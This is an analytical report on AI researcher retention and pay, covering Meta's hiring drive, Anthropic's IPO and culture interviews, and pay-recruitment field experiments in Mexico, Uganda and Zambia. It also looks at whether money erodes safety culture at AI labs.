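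Anthropic's workforce is also very new. People in AI puts the median tenure of its researchers at 0.8 years, which mostly reflects rapid hiring. New employees tend to stay for a while, especially if no shares vest in the first year. If nobody leaves in their first year and 20% of staff leave in each year after that, a lab with three-quarters of its staff in their first year loses 5% of its staff annually. A lab with only a quarter in their first year loses 15%, even though it is equally good at keeping people. Zeki's data imply a similar threefold difference between Anthropic, at 7%, and OpenAI, at 21%. The newness of Anthropic's workforce cannot explain SignalFire's 80%, however, because SignalFire followed each hire for a full two years.

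SignalFire suggests another reason, that engineers like to work on products they admire and use, and Claude was popular with developers. Strong models probably help a lab recruit, but keeping researchers also helps it build strong models, so either could be the cause. DeepMind's recent departures came while Google was pushing hard to improve its Gemini models, and some of the people who left disliked that push.

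There is reasonably good evidence of an advantage over OpenAI, but poor evidence of what causes it. Separating the effect of mission from that of money would require comparing researchers at different labs who had similar jobs, joined at the same time and stood to forfeit similar amounts by leaving. Public profiles aren't enough for this comparison because they don't list unvested shares.

### Departures after the flotation

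Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 made a better test possible. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* appeared on the day trading began. Many employees now have more money than they could spend, and they are gradually becoming free to sell their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. More shares can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion after the company reports its 2026 results.

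Selling restrictions and vesting affect departures differently. An employee who resigns keeps vested shares and can sell them when the restriction ends, so nobody has to stay at Anthropic until February to profit from them. Some may wait anyway, to have the cash before they quit. If people stay for their unvested shares, departures should be most common among early employees whose large grants have finished vesting, and people who joined in 2025 should mostly stay until their shares vest. If people stay for the mission, many of the early employees should keep working even though they no longer need the pay.

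Where early employees go would also help explain why they left. Someone who leaves to fund or do safety research elsewhere has not abandoned Anthropic's stated purpose, whereas a move to a competitor for a bigger equity grant would fit the money explanation better. Retirement would suggest that the mission was not enough to keep that person working, but it would not show whether the mission mattered to them earlier. A wave of departures in early 2027 would also need to be compared with departures after other technology IPOs, since some newly rich employees would leave in any case.

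*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports, based on one anonymous source, that Amodei has worried about new staff joining for the money. If he is right, people who joined in 2026 should leave faster than those who joined in 2022 did at the same stage, particularly if the share price falls.

### Losses at Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab

In the spring of 2023, Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to roughly two, according to Zeki's data. Slower growth could explain much of the fall. If 10% of staff left every year, the ratio would fall from 12 to 2 when annual headcount growth dropped from 110% to 10%. The latest quarter was also incomplete when Zeki compiled its data in August.

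Individual departures suggest that Google's losses are real. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid to bring him back from Character.AI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic two days later. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop.

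Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in labs that had not yet gone public, and low morale. Some had joined to do open-ended science and resented being asked to build products. In 2025, DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, with a six-month embargo on some papers.

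If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, the lab gained specialists in language and multimodal models, contrary to Nolan's report of a "net loss" in language models. These specialists made up 15.6% of the people who joined and 19.2% of those who left, so about 31 joined for every 19 who left. Their share of the staff may still have shrunk, and the newcomers may have been less experienced than the people they replaced.

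Thinking Machines Lab had far fewer people, and Meta hired seven of its founding members, according to AI Directory, which cites Business Insider. Andrew Tulloch was among the co-founders who went to Meta. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year when she announced her departure in July 2026. She said the role had affected her health, and The Information then reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Thinking Machines also hired researchers from Meta, including Weiyao Wang, who had spent eight years there, and Kenneth Li, who had spent about ten months.

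### What Meta's hiring bought

Meta had trouble keeping AI staff before it created MSL. Buntz (2025) reports in *Google abandons $200M Scale AI partnership after Meta's $14.3B stake* that 4.3% of Meta's AI employees left for rival labs in 2024, the second-highest rate in the industry. Meta's 2025 hiring campaign attracted recruits from Scale AI, as well as Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

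In August 2025 Meta split MSL into four groups, its fourth overhaul of its AI work in six months, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Some recruits had left within weeks of joining. A Meta spokesperson said that some attrition was normal and that most of those leaving had been at the company for years. This is a fair defence of the new recruits' record, but it means Meta was also losing experienced staff while paying heavily for newcomers. Gizmodo reported that some of the long-serving employees went to OpenAI.

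Buntz reported in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* that Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025. That equals a fifth of MSL's roughly 3,000 employees. The cuts fall within the twelve months of the People in AI count, so some of the 785 departures were probably dismissals. If half of those cut were research scientists, they would account for about 300 of the 785.

The upheaval spread in 2026. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) dates a sharp decline in Meta's engineering culture to about April. In June, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described open revolt among 6,500 staff after Meta assigned engineers to label data, and Bosworth himself called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta's leaders had also planned to shrink teams by 60% before Zuckerberg changed his mind, according to a Reuters investigation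 summarised in *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026). Klaric described the resulting culture as mercenary. People who left Meta in 2026 may therefore have had reasons other than the high pay given to a few recruits.

Meta could still hire, and three founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI joined in June 2026 to test and improve Meta's safety protocols (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). But Axios reported in August that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI. Tulloch left in September after less than a year.

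Meta wanted better models, and its hiring has had modest results so far. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Meta's Muse models outside the top two. Meta started from the disappointing Llama 4, so the recruits may have improved its models a good deal without overtaking labs that were also improving.

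## What testimony, staff conduct and pay experiments show about money and safety culture

Career data show who moved between labs, but not what the people who stayed care about or what they would do if safety and revenue conflicted. Executives and researchers have made confident claims about this since Meta began its hiring campaign. Economists have run experiments on a similar question, whether better pay attracts less committed people to public service.

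### Missionaries and mercenaries

In a memo to OpenAI staff that leaked around 1 July 2025, Altman predicted that Meta's methods would "lead to very deep cultural problems". According to Futurism's *Leaky Ship*, he wrote that he was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was, that there would always be some mercenaries, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

There is a good case for his view. A lab that pays far above the market attracts people who would work on almost anything for that money, and they have little reason to object when managers rush a release. Large equity grants also give people who joined for the mission a financial interest in avoiding anything that slows the company down, because it can reduce the value of their shares. The average Anthropic employee held more than $40 million in stock at the flotation, so a safety decision that cut the share price by 10%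 would cost them over $4 million. Few people would consciously trade safety for money, but the prospect of losing that much makes it tempting to find the arguments for caution unconvincing.

This second worry applies less to Meta than to Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so an MSL researcher who delays a model probably does little damage to Meta's share price. A bonus tied to a launch date would be more dangerous, but the terms of Meta's bonuses are not public.

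Altman's critics pointed out that he was offering money too. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* that Altman told staff OpenAI's stock had "much more upside" than Meta's and hinted at changes to researchers' pay. Gizmodo took this as a quiet admission that the mission might no longer be enough, and TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* accused him of a double standard. The charge is fair, but it does not show that he was wrong about Meta's culture.

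Talented people can want both money and a mission. Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to pursue their own approach. Some expect AI to automate much of their work, which gives even someone devoted to safety a reason to accept a large offer while it lasts. Wealth can also make people more independent. A researcher with $20 million can refuse a project, criticise the company or resign much more easily than one who depends on their next salary payment.

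Labs that emphasise their mission also offer very high pay. When Axios reported that Amodei feared new recruits were coming for the money, the engineer Gergely Orosz replied that Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other AI lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* collected similar reactions, including one developer's remark that nobody can really test conviction while pay is so high.

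### Who leaves and who joins

Suppose a lab has five equally able researchers, who value working for its mission at $0, $1 million, $3 million, $10 million and $30 million a year. Each will leave if a rival offers a raise larger than that amount, so a rival that pays $5 million a year more hires the first three. The lab loses most of its researchers, but the average value that those who remain place on the mission is $20 million, compared with $8.8 million for the original five.

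If the lab matches the rival's pay, all five stay and the average remains $8.8 million. Matching also changes who applies. If five outside candidates had the same range of values, only the two most committed would join while the lab paid $5 million less than its rival. If it paid slightly more than the rival, all five would join, and the average among its recruits would fall from $20 million to $8.8 million.

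Poaching and matching therefore affect a lab's culture in opposite ways. Meta's offers may have left OpenAI with fewer but more committed researchers, while OpenAI's awards in August 2025 gave less committed researchers a reason to stay. Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers should have made Anthropic's staff more committed on average, until Anthropic's rising share price had much the same effect as a large pay rise.

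Real offers are less uniform than this. If Meta offered $75 million a year to a researcher earning $10 million, the $65 million raise would exceed the $30 million that the most committed person places on the mission. A rival that makes such offers to a few chosen people can hire away a lab's most committed staff as well as the rest. Unvested shares can also keep a researcher at a lab even if they care nothing for its mission.

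Loyalty to a lab's mission is also different from concern for safety. Someone who believes OpenAI must build superintelligence before anyone else may turn down any sum from Meta and still oppose delaying a release. A researcher who left OpenAI because they distrusted its safety work would count as uncommitted in the example.

### Recruitment experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2012), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied a 2011 drive by Mexico's government to hire 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The government advertised a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. Applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

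The higher wage attracted more able applicants who were at least as motivated. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments, reports that they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and 0.09 higher on the index of public service motivation. The difference in motivation is small, enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The higher wage also raised the share of job offers accepted from about 43% to 58%. But the motivation scores came from what applicants wrote in an exam for a job they wanted, and the economists did not test how well the recruits later worked.

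*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found nearly the opposite in rural Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Promoters' earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job with different earnings. Some leaflets listed at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), others up to 30,000, and others up to 200,000 (about $59).

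The highest advertised earnings drew around three applicants per vacancy, against two for the lowest, but put off women who had already volunteered in health care. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, recruits who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. They also carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, a central part of the job.

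Deserranno showed the same leaflets to other women and asked some of them to describe the job. About 47% of those who saw the highest figure thought the job put private goals and earning money ahead of community health, compared with 40% in the comparison group. People who know little about a job can judge what the work is like by its pay, and here the high figure discouraged the candidates BRAC most wanted.

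*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied advertised career prospects instead of pay. When Zambia's government recruited health assistants for remote communities in 2010, the posters stressed a civil service career in half of 48 districts and serving the community in the other half. All recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. Any later difference in their work should therefore reflect who had applied, not what they hoped to gain by working hard.

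The career posters drew applicants with better exam results. Their average concern for the community was slightly lower, 2.34 against 2.51 on the researchers' scale, although that gap could be due to chance. Local panels chose mainly by skill, and the most skilled applicants cared equally about the community whichever poster was used. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children was 25% lower in the areas they served.

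Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what applicants could earn elsewhere. To apply their logic to AI salaries, suppose nobody values a lab's mission at more than $30 million a year. A lab that pays $5 million cannot hire anyone who could earn more than $35 million elsewhere. If it raises its pay to $10 million, it can hire a star who could earn $39 million, but only one who values the mission at more than $29 million. With the same raise, a researcher who could earn $12 million elsewhere needs to value the mission at only $2 million, down from $7 million. Higher pay attracts both very committed stars and less committed people of lower ability, and its effect on the culture depends on which the lab hires.

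### Why the results differ, and whether they apply to millionaires

The Mexican government raised its advertised wage by a third for a job that was clearly public service. In Uganda the highest advertised earnings were nearly 29 times the lowest, and the job was a new mixture of charity and sales that candidates could easily misjudge. The BRAC officer also had only two or three applicants to choose from, while the Zambian panels interviewed almost five per position and could pick the most able. Disappointment may explain some of the quitting in Uganda, since many women who had read "up to 200,000" probably earned far less. Ashraf and colleagues describe the Ugandan result as the effect of a bad surprise about earnings.

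High pay therefore seems most likely to drive away committed people when they know little about the employer and the employer cannot be choosy. Established frontier labs are well known to researchers and have many applicants, so they more closely resemble the Mexican and Zambian employers. MSL in the summer of 2025 was more like BRAC. It was a new division without a model of its own, and it was best known for the size of its offers. A researcher who cared about safety could reasonably have taken those offers as a sign of what Meta valued.

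The Mexican applicants were responding to a difference of about $125 a month, which matters a great deal on a low income, whereas another $50 million changes very little in the daily life of someone who is already rich. Fortune (2026) described money as an unlikely reason for Noam Shazeer and John Jumper to leave Google, because Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal. It added that the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs could turn ordinary riches into wealth that lasts for generations. Very rich people may also want money for status, or to give away.

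Household visits are also a poor proxy for safety culture because they happen every week and are easy to count, while safety culture depends on rare decisions, such as whether to report a worrying test result the night before a launch. None of the experiments measured such decisions. They also studied who applies for a job, so they cannot show how growing wealth changes people who already work at a lab.

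### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic tries to select directly for commitment by giving every candidate a culture interview with an employee. One applicant told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety measures that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script.

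Two former employees told Mills that the stock question was not previously part of the process, although posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025. If Anthropic added the question as its valuation rose, that would fit the report that Amodei has doubts about newer recruits.

Candidates can give the desired answer to the question without sacrificing anything. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. Suppose half of all candidates are committed, and 90% of them pass the interview. If 40% of the uncommitted also pass, 69% of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises the pass rate of the uncommitted to 80%, that share falls to 53%, barely above the 50% expected without the interview. Candidates also have more incentive to prepare a good answer as the value of Anthropic's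 shares rises, so the interview is likely to work least well when the company most needs to screen out uncommitted candidates.

One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Most employees would surely feel the same, so the question may sometimes penalise honest candidates. An interview that rewards agreement with the company's views could also screen out people who would challenge its leaders, which would undermine a culture in which staff speak up.

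In a post described by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, Amodei said that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This gives rivals a reason to copy the practice. Competition for researchers could then improve safety across the industry, but only if researchers really choose employers on that basis, and those who join for the shares are unlikely to admit it to either company.

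### Dissent among highly paid researchers

Interviews with staff are weaker evidence than how staff act when they disagree with their employer. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it now employs more than 5,000 people. Growth on that scale would have diluted the original culture even if pay had been modest, so this testimony does not show that money was the cause. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

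Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, was much harsher. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His complaint is more about what Anthropic is building than why its staff work there. A company full of sincere believers could still be dangerous if it builds very powerful systems, and its good reputation might increase the danger by reassuring people who would otherwise object.

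Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. On the day of the flotation, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

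Coxon's resignation supports both sides of the argument about money. A safety researcher concluded that Anthropic was behaving recklessly, which counts against its culture. But his colleagues' public support suggests that staff still felt able to disagree with their leaders, even with large gains expected from the flotation two months later. In one respect they risked more than he did, because they still had jobs and unvested shares at Anthropic.

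A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Curi counts more than 1,000 signatories and The Next Web more than 1,300. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic together had over 9,000 employees, so even if all 1,300 signatories had worked there, they would have been only about one in seven of the staff. Signing with a thousand others also carries less risk than criticising an employer alone.

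Curi argues that the competition for talent gave top researchers enormous leverage. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to the rapid progress of its technology. People close to the companies told Curi that public hostility to AI had also influenced executives.

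Scarcity probably explains this leverage better than pay does. Fortune (2025) cited estimates that only about 2,000 people worldwide can advance the most capable models. Employers would have to listen to these people even if they paid them less, and the same scarcity raises their pay. A better test of whether wealth encourages dissent would compare employees who had already sold shares with colleagues who had similar views but mostly unvested stock. If money makes people independent, the first group should have signed more often.

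Leverage also has limits. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi saw the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate, while OpenAI described them as a response to a breach of trust.

### MSL's safety record and Wang's warning

If using money to recruit researchers damages safety culture, the damage should be easiest to find at MSL. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades the main AI companies on safety. It gave Meta an F in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025. In the same three rounds, Anthropic received a C, a C+ and a C+, and OpenAI received a D+, a C and a C+.

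Meta's poor grades cannot be blamed on its 2025 pay packages, because it received its worst grade six months before MSL existed. It had already chosen to let outsiders download its Llama models, which makes it easy for users to remove the safeguards. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish about their policies and tests, so they measure employees' behavior only indirectly. MSL had not released a model by December 2025; its first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

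Wang, whom Meta obtained through the most expensive deal of its campaign, has since warned about superintelligence. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He doubted that people could keep control of AI that improved itself without constraints. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes his criticism of "lazy thinking" in the industry, by which he meant treating superintelligence as inevitable.

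The warning counts against the idea that people who move for money stop caring about risk, or at least stop talking about it. It also suited Meta, because Zuckerberg wants most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to self-improving AI, a policy that would disadvantage Meta less than it would rivals with stronger models. Meta was not cutting back its own investment. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure.

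When critics asked why he was building something he considered so dangerous, Wang replied that the path was not inevitable and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. A delay that long is a commercial sacrifice, so it is better evidence of restraint than a social media post, but only if Meta delayed the model for safety reasons. Companies also hold back models that do not work well enough, as Meta did with Behemoth in 2025.
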